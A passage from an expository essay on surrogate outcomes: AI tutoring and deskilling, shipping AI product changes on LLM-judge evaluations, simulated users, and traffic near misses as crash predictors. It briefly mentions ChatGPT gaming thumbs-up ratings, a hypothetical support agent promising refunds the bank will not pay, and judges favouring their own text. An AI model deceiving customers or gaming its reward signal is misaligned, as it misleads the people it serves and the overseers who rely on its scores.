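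The whole session, including the quiz at the end, averaged just under an hour. Like the Turkish trial, the experiment shows that people acquired less of a new skill, but it doesn't show that anyone lost an existing skill.

### When AI help improved later results

Other researchers have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed a random half to use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of that half did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) above the control group's 56.3%.

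Students in the AI group were still 5.1 points ahead on another unaided test a week later. This result is especially useful because they had broken the rules more often during the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a modest share of the gain.

Assisted performance was a poor surrogate here too, but this time it understated what students had learned. Essays written with AI available were barely better than the control group's. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the students who had used it before wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question than the control group did. A firm therefore can't correct assisted scores by subtracting a fixed allowance for the AI's contribution, because those scores sometimes understate learning already.

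The main difference from the Turkish trial seems to be what students used the AI for. The undergraduates most often asked for explanations, and they spent less time drafting and more time reading. In Turkey, students who copied an answer missed practice in the skill that the exam would test. The subject may also matter, because a good explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but people probably need practice to solve equations or debug a program.

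Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments, which averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from settings where it acted as a coach. For example, an AI tutor based on the course textbook raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), an earlier trial with 274 people, found that mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved learning compared with no help.

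These experiments differed in their students, subjects and tests, so the pattern across them is only suggestive. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is stronger evidence that design matters, because both used the same model in the same school. But GPT Tutor only avoided a loss and did not produce a gain.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Finding more adenomas lowers patients' later risk of bowel cancer, so a fall in doctors' detection rates could eventually lead to more deaths.

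*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

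This is much weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, because there was no control group that went without the change. Patients may have been healthier in the second period, or detection may vary with the season. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The interval also appears to treat all 1,443 procedures as independent, although only 19 doctors performed them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

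In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

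The Norwegian study wasn't randomized either, and its result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors had also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

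The two studies may both be right, because they measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when they performed the unassisted procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed their final procedures on average about four months after those with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors work without AI again.

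Longer studies of learners also lack random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. People whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except those linked to two elite competitions. *The 50 percent problem*, a newsletter essay, describes a preprint that followed about 27,000 Chinese pupils from 2023 to 2025. About half came to use AI for all of their homework, and according to the essay, this caused them to learn less. But pupils chose whether to use AI this way, and those already losing interest in school may have been the most likely to do so.

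The randomized experiments followed people for a few minutes to a week. The studies that lasted months or years compared groups whose skills may have differed for reasons other than AI use. Neither kind of study establishes that AI assistance causes a lasting loss of skill.

### A short test without the assistant

A product team could learn more by adding a brief unassisted test to its experiments. At the end of the second week, the firm with the coding assistant could show a random sample of users from both groups ten commands, some of them destructive, and ask them, without the assistant's help, which they would refuse to run. A difference in scores would then reflect what people could do themselves. In Turkey, an unassisted exam within the same 90 minutes reversed the conclusion drawn from practice scores.

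Ordinary usage data can't replace such a test. Firms can observe huge numbers of people using skills they already have, but they rarely observe whether people are forming new ones, a problem that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the stock–formation gap. Controlled studies can measure new skills, but only in small groups. Putting the test inside a product experiment would let firms measure new skills in much larger groups.

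The firm could also test people before they get the new version, as the researchers did in the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Measuring each person's change in score would usually make the comparison more precise. Participants in that experiment who requested AI help did worse after the help was removed. But they had chosen to ask for it, so the firm should compare everyone assigned to each version, regardless of how much they used it.

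Cheating would be a serious problem. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second pilot after stricter warnings. The researchers eventually switched to a platform where they could check screen recordings. If heavy users of an assistant are more likely to cheat, cheating will raise their scores and hide the loss the test is meant to detect. Many users would also refuse to take a test, and those who agreed might differ between the two versions.

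A firm would need a large sample to detect a small loss. GPT Base lowered exam scores by about 0.19 standard deviations, and a firm would need about 430 test-takers per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If two weeks with the coding assistant caused a tenth of that loss, the firm would need about 43,000 per version.

Unassisted skill may matter little when the assistant is always available and does the task reliably, just as few adults need to do long division. It matters more when people have to catch the assistant's mistakes. To measure that ability, the firm could leave the assistant on, include some faulty suggestions in a safe practice environment, and count how many each user notices. The right test depends on the late outcome the firm cares about.

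To validate either test, researchers would need to run a series of randomized trials comparing assistants. In each trial, people would keep their assigned version throughout, take the short test in the second week, and be tested on the same skill again six months or a year later. If the early effects reliably predicted the later ones, the test would be validated for assistants of the kind tested, provided that some of those assistants impaired learning.

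This is feasible for a common skill because every test-taker provides a score. With 5,000 people per version, chance would typically shift an estimated effect by only about 0.02 standard deviations. If 20 such trials showed a correlation of 0.8 between early and late effects, the 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. As with platform tests, researchers should estimate the early and late effects from different halves of each trial's participants.

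Contractor and Reyes provide one such pair of results, but the two were measured only a week apart, and the assistant improved learning. No comparable pair exists for an assistant that weakened people's skills. The short test will overstate the harm if such losses usually fade when people adapt or practise alone, and understate it if they grow with each month of use.

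## Releasing AI changes on offline evaluations alone

A test of unassisted skill still needs real users and a week or two of their time. An offline evaluation needs no users, because an LLM judge (a language model that follows written criteria) can grade the old and new versions' answers to the same tasks. This is so much cheaper than an A/B test that teams may want to release some changes based on the evaluation alone. They would then be using the score as a surrogate for how the change will affect live users.

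*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, develops its support agents. An LLM judge scores each new version on real or simulated conversations, and only versions that do at least as well as the current one proceed to an A/B test. The team trusts the judge only if human raters agree with one another, and it adjusts the judge's instructions to match the raters' instructions.

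Agreement with people shows that the judge grades replies as a person would, but not that a version with better grades will serve customers better. One reason is that users change their prompts in response to the model, so a fixed benchmark and a live test measure different quantities, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out. For example, customers who discover that a new agent can handle refunds may bring it harder cases than any in the test set.

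Schultzberg (2026), in the Spotify preprint *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team would need to establish trial-level surrogacy before skipping the A/B test. This means that across many past changes, the effects on the evaluation predicted the effects on users.

### Good for patients, useless for comparing drugs

The idea comes from meta-analyses of clinical trials, and breast cancer shows why researchers needed it. When patients take drugs before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no tumour left. These patients relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44), so the result is a good sign for an individual patient. But *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that it was almost useless for comparing treatments. Across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained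 only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

That percentage is the trial-level R². For an AI product, each past change takes the place of a trial. Write τ_S for a change's true effect on the evaluation score and τ_Y for its true effect on the online outcome. Across a class of comparable changes,

R² = Cov(τ_S, τ_Y)² / (Var(τ_S) × Var(τ_Y))

This is the squared correlation between the two effects. It is 1 if a linear function of the effect on the score predicts the online effect exactly, and 0 if no linear function helps predict it.

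Some cancer surrogates predict much better. In one type of early breast cancer, treatment effects on the time until relapse or death predicted effects on survival with an R² of 0.85, in an analysis that left out one outlying trial. Using this surrogate could roughly halve the time before researchers can analyse a trial. But a strong correlation may not hold in later analyses. In advanced colorectal cancer, the R² between effects on tumour progression and effects on survival was 0.98 in an analysis of 10 trials and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22.

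Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of later treatments may have weakened this relation. When a tumour progresses, doctors change the treatment, which can cancel a difference between the original drugs. A software team can weaken the relation in its own records in the same way, by giving extra human support to an agent with weak scores. The agent then does better with customers than its score predicts.

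### Surrogacy within and across experiments

The surrogacy assumption from the job-training trials, also called the Prentice criterion, concerns people within one experiment, while trial-level surrogacy concerns how experiments compare with one another. Schultzberg uses two constructed examples to prove that either can hold without the other.

Suppose every change raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 points and affects a user's outcome only through the surrogate, so the Prentice criterion holds exactly in each experiment. Suppose also that the effect of a point on the outcome differs from one change to the next, so that each change's total effect on the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A change that raises the surrogate by 2 points is then just as likely to harm users as one that raises it by 1, so the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the direction of the effect on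 the outcome.

Now suppose that every change has the same effect on the outcome as on the surrogate, so the trial-level R² is 1, but each user's surrogate also contains random noise unrelated to their outcome. Because of this noise, knowing which version a user had improves the prediction of their outcome even when their surrogate is known, so the Prentice criterion fails.

A team usually can't check the Prentice criterion with offline evaluations, because they score tasks, while the outcome is measured in people. It can check trial-level surrogacy if it has records of enough changes that it both evaluated offline and tested in experiments.

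### Recovering the relation from a noisy log

Schultzberg works through an invented example of an AI support agent. The judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The online outcome is the share of problems resolved without a human taking over and without the customer making contact again within seven days. The firm has a log of 200 past changes, with effects in percentage points:

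| | Effect on evaluation score | Effect on online resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Average across changes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance of measurement noise | 1 | 0.09 |

The true R² is 0.6, but the firm sees only estimated effects, and noise makes the relation look weaker. A reliability ratio is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between changes. It is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 for the evaluation and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the A/B tests, so

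observed R² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

An analyst who only plotted the log might dismiss a fairly good evaluation. To correct the R², the analyst subtracts the noise variance, known from the tests' standard errors, which reduces the observed variances from 5 and 0.18 to 4 and 0.09. The covariance, about 0.465, needs no correction as long as the evaluation and the A/B test use separate data. The platform tests did not meet this condition, because their short and long effects came from the same users. The corrected R² is 0.465² / (4 × 0.09), or 0.6.

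If the judge instead grades the same live conversations that produce the outcome, the errors are no longer independent. In a simulation where their correlation was 0.5, the corrected R² averaged 0.98 instead of 0.6.

A log can also mislead if it includes only changes that passed an earlier offline check, as at Nubank. Such a check narrows the range of scores, and subtracting the noise can then remove more variance than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this made a true R² of 0.6 look like 1. A firm can correct for the check if it knows the check's exact rule.

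### Ship, test or kill

A manager can't tell from an R² of 0.6 whether to release a change that scored 2 points higher. Medicine has the same difficulty, and German health-technology assessors use cut-offs for R² that *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls arbitrary. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed an alternative, the surrogate threshold effect. In Schultzberg's version, this is the smallest improvement in the evaluation score that makes the risk of a harmful release acceptably low.

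The derivation assumes that the true effects of past and future changes follow the same bell-shaped joint distribution. For a new change with a measured score difference of *x*, the predicted online effect is

m(*x*) = 0.05 + (0.465 / 5) × (*x* − 0.5)

Dividing by 5, the variance including noise, makes the prediction suitably cautious about a noisy score. The uncertainty that remains has a variance of

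v = 0.09 − 0.465² / 5 ≈ 0.047

which is a standard deviation of about 0.216 points. If the firm accepts a 10% chance that a released change does not improve resolution, the prediction must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. Setting m(*x*) equal to 0.277 gives

*x* = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 2.94

The firm therefore ships a change without an A/B test if its score rises by at least 2.94 points. The same calculation for the risk of wrongly discarding a promising change gives a lower threshold of −3.02 points, and the firm drops any change that falls below it. It A/B tests everything in between.

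Of 1,000 changes, the firm would ship about 137, drop 58 and A/B test the other 805. About 7 of the 137 would fail to help or do harm, fewer than the 10% limit allows, because most of the shipped changes score well above the threshold. Even a fairly strong relation therefore lets the firm skip only a fifth of the A/B tests. With an R² of 0.3, the threshold rises to 4.84 points and the firm ships fewer than 3% of changes, while with an R² of 0.9, it falls to 1.85 and the firm ships 27%.

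In this example, the offline evaluation predicts true online effects almost as well as a single A/B test does. The measured score difference explains 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the variation in those effects, and the A/B test's estimate explains 50%. Many real changes have effects that are small compared with the noise in a test, so a firm that insists on testing everything is also often guessing. But a randomized test gives an unbiased estimate even for a change unlike any before it, while the evaluation's 48% depends on the new change resembling those in the log.

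In practice, a firm also has to estimate the thresholds. In simulations with a target of 5%, one in five logs of 100 changes produced a rule that exceeded the target, compared with 6% of logs of 400 changes. The rules failed more seriously when a fifth of the changes followed a different, weaker relation without the firm's knowledge. The estimate of the overall R² was almost correct, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, against a limit of 10%.

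### When the judge treats two versions differently

An LLM judge's mistakes are fairly harmless if its error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose it recognizes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of bad ones (its specificity). The measured difference between the versions' shares of good replies is then 85% of the true difference, since 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. The direction stays the same, and the firm can divide the measured difference by 0.85 to estimate the true one.

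Now suppose the judge is slightly worse at recognizing good replies in the new version's style, with a sensitivity of 87%. The old version answers 63% of tasks well and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes

0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55% of the old version's replies

0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30% of the new version's replies

It therefore shows a loss of 0.25 points. Adding tasks makes this estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias. If the firm knows only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

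The error can also favour a new version. If the judge were 3 points more sensitive to the new replies, a change with no real benefit would appear to gain almost 2 points. Schultzberg cites research that found language models give higher scores to their own text, so this could easily happen when a firm switches its agent to the model that does the judging. To measure the bias, the firm can have people grade a sample of replies from both versions.

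### Headlines that tell readers the point

For a test on real data, Schultzberg used the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of randomized headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Removing tests with faulty randomization or too few readers left 183 headline changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded each headline five times, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked.

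The judge and click measurements were good, with reliability ratios of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. At a 10% risk, a headline would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule all 183 changes went to an A/B test and none shipped.

This was the right decision given the data, but the result is weak evidence against LLM judges in general. The judge graded how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. People often click because a headline withholds something, so a clearer headline may well get fewer clicks. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. Even a high R² would not have made the evaluation a good guide to what readers value, because clickbait also gets clicks.

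Two other sources report much stronger relations. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes for companies to test. An independent language model's overall scores for the proposals correlated with the online results at 0.67, an R² of about 0.45. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between offline scores and online results. In tests, their card-delivery agent also scored 37 points higher on a measure of customer satisfaction than earlier versions.

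Neither result is enough to justify skipping tests. A correlation of 0.8 across ten versions, for example, would have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. Large early improvements can also make a poor evaluation look predictive. Suppose half the changes in a log are minor edits to a prompt and half are replacements of the whole model. Within each group, the effects on the score and on users are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. If the edits average −3 on both measures and the replacements average +3, the pooled R² is 0.81, but the score is no help in telling a good edit from a bad one. The firm should define its classes of changes before seeing the results and build a separate rule for each.

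### Missing evidence after the rule takes effect

Before the support agent's maker adopts a rule, every change in its log has both a score and an A/B result. Afterwards, it runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94, so it learns nothing more about the users of the versions it ships without a test. Those are the users the risk limit is meant to protect.

Releasing changes on offline evaluations alone is especially dangerous if developers learn to improve the score without improving the product, as happened when ChatGPT was trained on thumbs-up ratings. Large gains in the score are the most suspicious, but the changes that produce them are the ones released without an A/B test. Schultzberg proves that the results of the remaining A/B tests are compatible with any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0% to 100%.

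The remedy is an audit experiment, in which the firm A/B tests a random fraction of the changes it would otherwise ship untested, as it releases them. The choice must be random because if managers audit only the changes they doubt, the results won't represent the rest. In the running example, audited changes should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average, and a much lower figure would show that the old relation no longer holds.

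A simulation compared firms with and without audits. In each round, 150 changes arrived and the firm shipped about 19 of them under the rule. From the seventh round on, true score gains beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users. Without audits, 31% of shipped changes, about six per round, failed to help or did harm from that point, and monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the firm audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. The number of releases that failed to help or did harm fell from 59 to 23 per run.

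Auditing 40% of releases gives up much of the saving. The audits measure only what the original A/B tests measured, which here is resolution within seven days. The firm could let some audits run for a year, as a holdout, to see whether the benefits last.

### A harm outside the outcome

The 10% limit applies only to the error of shipping a change that fails to improve the average of the chosen outcome. It doesn't limit the size of the loss when the rule is wrong. More importantly, it doesn't limit harms that the chosen outcome leaves out, however many changes the log contains.

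Suppose a new support agent promises refunds that the bank will not pay. Customers leave satisfied, and most don't get in touch again within seven days, so the firm counts their problems as resolved. The customers find out a month later, when the money hasn't arrived. An offline judge that can't see the bank's payment records might also pass these replies. Offline scores and the seven-day resolution rate would then rise together, making the evaluation look like a better surrogate while the firm did more and more harm. Similarly, rosiglitazone did lower blood sugar, but that didn't show it was safe for the heart.

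Experience at Spotify suggests that side effects are common. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because of secondary measures such as crashes, session length or retention, and that no offline evaluation had flagged these problems. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, gives the same figure and attributes the rollbacks to guardrail metrics, which a firm watches for harm but does not try to improve. Spotify sells its testing software to other companies, so it has an interest in making tests look necessary. Some of the alarms may also be false. If a firm checks a harmless change on ten independent metrics at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, the change has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Still, it is hard to see how an evaluation of answer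 quality could reveal that an app crashes more often.

A firm could build a second rule for a harm it has thought of in advance, using a log of how past changes affected that harm. But if the harm appears late, the log would have to come from long experiments, and if the harm is rare, the differences in the log would be almost entirely noise.

### Simulated users

Some researchers also replace the users with language models. In a simulated A/B test, they prompt a model to respond to one version of the product as if it were a person with a given age, location or history. A firm can generate thousands of these responses without exposing anyone to a bad version.

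In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one. They use experiments with real people to learn how human outcomes relate to simulated responses and personal characteristics, then apply that relation to new simulations. This method is a surrogate index and needs the same surrogacy and comparability assumptions.

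Because a language model can give a different answer each time, a single response is a noisy surrogate. Averaging *K* responses for each simulated person improves its reliability:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / *K*)

If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, one response has a reliability of 0.2, and the average of ten responses has a reliability of about 0.71.

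The researchers also used the Upworthy archive and GPT-4o-mini, but asked the model to predict how often people would click. In 417 tests that compared a question with another kind of headline, questions lowered the actual click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The raw predictions gave a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the true effect. Correcting them with two flexible machine-learning methods gave falls of 0.079 and 0.072 points. The paper describes this as closing the gap because the remaining differences could be due to chance, but the closer estimate was only about two-thirds of the true effect.

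This is consistent with the very low R² in Schultzberg's analysis of the same archive, because the model there judged clarity rather than clicks, and estimating the average effect of one familiar type of change is easier than predicting which of many different changes will succeed. Predicting the effect of a new product feature is harder still. In a simulation, Persson and colleagues learned the relation from two existing versions and applied it to a third that also affected people directly. The estimate was off by 0.14, against a true effect of 0.72. They conclude that tests on simulated users are "correct only by assumption", and that those assumptions are hardest to defend for truly new treatments, where simulation would save the most.

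Predicting long-term outcomes from an offline evaluation requires a second surrogate. The simulated click has to predict the real click, and the real click has to predict whether the person is better off a year later. If each link has an R² of 0.6 and the errors in the two links are unrelated, the R² for the whole chain is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The same applies to the support agent if the firm cares about customers a year from now, because the evaluation has to predict seven-day resolution, and seven-day resolution has to predict the result a year later. If the yearly effects had the same average and spread as the seven-day ones, the threshold for shipping would rise from 2.94 to about 4.3 points, and only about 4% of changes would reach it. If the second link reverses direction, as it did for clickbait on Facebook, a higher score predicts a worse result, and a firm that follows the rule will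 ship the wrong changes.

Persson and colleagues recommend a pilot with real people, and a larger one when a wrong release would have serious consequences or the treatment is unlike earlier ones. The firm can use the pilot to check within days whether real people click as the simulated ones did, but it would have to follow the same people for a year to check the link from clicks to long-term welfare.

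## Near misses on the road as predictors of crashes

Crashes are much rarer than exam scores or resolved support requests, which every user produces and a firm can collect by the thousands in a single test. An intersection may have only one or two collisions of a particular kind in a year, so engineers who change its traffic lights may wait years to learn whether they made it safer. Since the 1960s, they have looked for earlier evidence in near misses. Their methods are probably the best-developed attempt to find a surrogate for a rare and severe harm.

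### Measuring how close two cars came

A traffic conflict is a near miss, in which two road users come close to colliding and one often has to brake or swerve. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at traffic lights, defines two common measures of closeness. Time to collision is the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept their current path and speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 30 metres away has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. If a turning car clears a spot in an intersection and an oncoming car reaches it 1.5 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds.

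A car's computer can calculate time to collision during an encounter and use it to warn the driver. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that nobody knows the actual post-encroachment time until the second car has arrived. Engineers can therefore use it to judge an intersection, but not to prevent a collision in that encounter.

The simplest surrogate is a count of conflicts, meaning all encounters closer than some threshold. *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* (Arun, Haque and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers' thresholds vary with the traffic environment and the application. In a count, a gap of 0.2 seconds also has the same weight as one of 1.4 seconds, although the first was much nearer to a crash. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood,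 takes the size of each gap into account.

### Extrapolating to contact

Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, applied the theory to right-angle collisions, in which cars on crossing paths hit each other. They filmed intersections in Indiana for eight hours each and measured post-encroachment times from the video frame by frame. They divided the eight hours into 32 blocks of 15 minutes and looked at the shortest times in each block.

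The next step is to put a minus sign in front of every time, so that a gap of 4 seconds becomes −4 and closer encounters have higher values. A collision corresponds to zero or above. The average of many measurements tends to follow a bell curve, and in a similar way the maximum of a large block tends to follow a generalized extreme value distribution:

G(z) = exp( −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) )

G(z) is the probability that the closest encounter in a block is no closer than z. The parameter μ sets where the block maxima cluster, σ sets how widely they spread, and the tail parameter ξ sets how quickly very close encounters become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)).

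The analyst estimates the three parameters from the film and reads off the probability of reaching zero:

risk of a crash in one block = 1 − G(0)

Multiplying this by the number of blocks in a longer period gives the expected number of crashes in that period. Indiana averages about 12 hours of daylight a day, so a year contains about 17,650 daytime blocks.

Suppose μ is −4 and σ is 0.5 at some intersection, so the closest gap in a typical 15 minutes is about 4 seconds. If ξ is zero, the risk per block is 1 − exp(−e⁻⁸), or about 0.000335, and the model predicts 5.9 crashes a year. The table shows the results for other values of ξ.

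| Tail parameter ξ | Gap that about one block in 32 would undercut | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.8 seconds | 0 |
| −0.1 | 2.5 seconds | 0.002 |
| 0 | 2.3 seconds | 5.9 |
| +0.1 | 1.9 seconds | 49 |

Eight hours of film would look much the same in all four cases, but the predictions range from no crashes to almost one a week. When ξ is −0.2, the fitted distribution ends at −1.5, so under the model no gap can be shorter than 1.5 seconds and a crash is impossible. Songchitruksa and Tarko's standard errors for ξ ranged from 0.06 to 0.23, so an error of 0.1 would be ordinary.

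Strictly, the theory also applies only to very large blocks. The 12 intersections in their final analysis had between 31 and 327 gaps of six seconds or less in eight hours, or roughly one to ten per block. An alternative method, called peaks over threshold, fits a related distribution to all encounters closer than a chosen limit, rather than to the closest one in each block. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites several comparisons that favoured this method. However, a poorly chosen limit can bias the result.

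### Predicted and recorded crashes

The Indiana study is a severe test of the method because the researchers did not use crash records to fit their models. They filmed 16 intersections and dropped four that had too few short gaps. For the other 12, they compared the predictions with four years of recorded daytime crashes. In their final models, μ could rise in blocks with more short gaps, because versions without this adjustment predicted zero crashes at most sites. Six of the 12 results are below.

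| Recorded crashes | Predicted crashes | 95% interval for the prediction | Conditions during filming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 | |
| 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 | |
| 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 | |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 | |
| 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 | Rain in the afternoon rush hour |
| 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 | Queues backing up through the intersection |

The recorded number of crashes fell within the 95% interval at nine of the 12 sites, but this is weak support because most of the intervals were so wide. The prediction of 387 crashes counts as a success because its interval includes the recorded number, 7. The researchers also calculated the range of true crash rates that each site's record made plausible, and seven of the 12 predictions fell within the range for their site.

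They also report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and recorded crashes after leaving out the site with the queues. With that site included, their figures give a correlation of only about 0.2. Much of the 0.93 is due to the intersection with 18 crashes, and without either site the correlation is about 0.6. The model predicted no crashes at six sites, but 16 were recorded there in total. So the method could pick out the most dangerous intersections to some extent, but the engineers could learn little from it about the rest.

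The researchers found likely reasons for the two worst predictions. At one site, traffic backed up through the intersection, and the cameras recorded many very short gaps between slow cars. These gaps are not very dangerous, and a one-second gap is much more alarming when somebody has run a red light. At the other site, it rained for two hours, and drivers probably left more room than usual. Using those longer gaps to predict crashes for the whole year would have made the intersection seem too safe.

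More film would narrow the intervals. *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), the journal version of the study, used a simulation to estimate that three to six weeks of observation would give intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crash records. But the simulation started from a distribution that already had the right number of crashes built in. It therefore shows how much film the method needs when its assumptions are true, but it doesn't cover the effects of queues or rain.

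Another remedy is to pool information from similar sites, so that an unusual day at one site has less influence on ξ. Zheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Validating the Bayesian hierarchical extreme value model for traffic conflict-based crash estimation*, tried this for lane changes on freeways. Across 11 stretches of road, the pooled models estimated crashes more accurately and precisely than models fitted to each stretch separately.

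### Predicting the effect of a change

These studies estimate how many crashes a site has. An engineer who wants to lengthen a turning lane needs to know how many crashes the change will prevent, and a method can estimate one of these numbers well and the other badly.

A model that always predicts twice the true number of crashes will predict 20 before a change and 10 after it when the true numbers are 10 and 5. It is wrong about both numbers but right that crashes halve. A model can also predict the number of crashes at each site well but be wrong about the effect of a change. Busy intersections have more near misses and more crashes, partly because they have more traffic, so the two will be correlated across sites. As with correlation across users, this doesn't show that a change will affect both equally. A new signal timing that spaces cars out but leaves the traffic unchanged might reduce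 near misses by a third without reducing crashes by as much.

It can take years to learn from crash records whether a change made an intersection safer. If an intersection has six crashes in the four years before a change and three in the four years after, the difference of three is no larger than its standard error. Zheng and Sayed, in *Application of Extreme Value Theory for Before-After Road Safety Analysis*, therefore propose fitting the extreme value model to film from before and after a change and comparing the two crash estimates.

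Engineers have checked this approach on an extension of left-turn lanes. Recorded collisions fell by 56.2%, close to the near-miss model's estimate of 63.9%. The Indiana study could not provide this kind of evidence. But the comparison covers only one type of change, and that change reduced crashes. To establish trial-level surrogacy, engineers would need many such comparisons, including some for changes that made crashes more frequent.

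### The dispute over the accident triangle

Using near misses to judge a change makes sense only if near misses and crashes have the same causes. Workplace safety specialists have long argued about a similar assumption. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* explains that Herbert Heinrich studied accidents at around 1,500 organisations and concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. People draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers inferred that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

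In 2011 Manuele, once a devoted follower of Heinrich, called this a myth. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Taubitz, a safety director at General Motors, noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed the company's workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed that reducing minor injuries almost to zero would also eliminate deaths. Marriott argues that this belief does harm because it diverts effort from the most dangerous work to minor accidents.

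Heinrich's ratio of 29 minor injuries to one major injury can describe a workplace correctly without predicting how a safety measure will affect major injuries. Suppose a factory has 29 minor injuries a year, all from slips, and one major injury, from a fall off a roof. If new flooring halves the slips, the factory will have about 15 minor injuries a year and still one major injury.

Heinrich's defenders reply that he was writing about similar accidents. On that reading, a stumble on a roof helps predict falls from roofs, but a slip in the canteen does not. This narrower claim is more plausible, and traffic engineers assume something close to it when they use right-angle near misses to predict right-angle collisions. Even right-angle near misses may be too broad a category. In Indiana, short gaps caused by queues were counted together with those caused by red-light running, which led to the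 prediction of 387 crashes.

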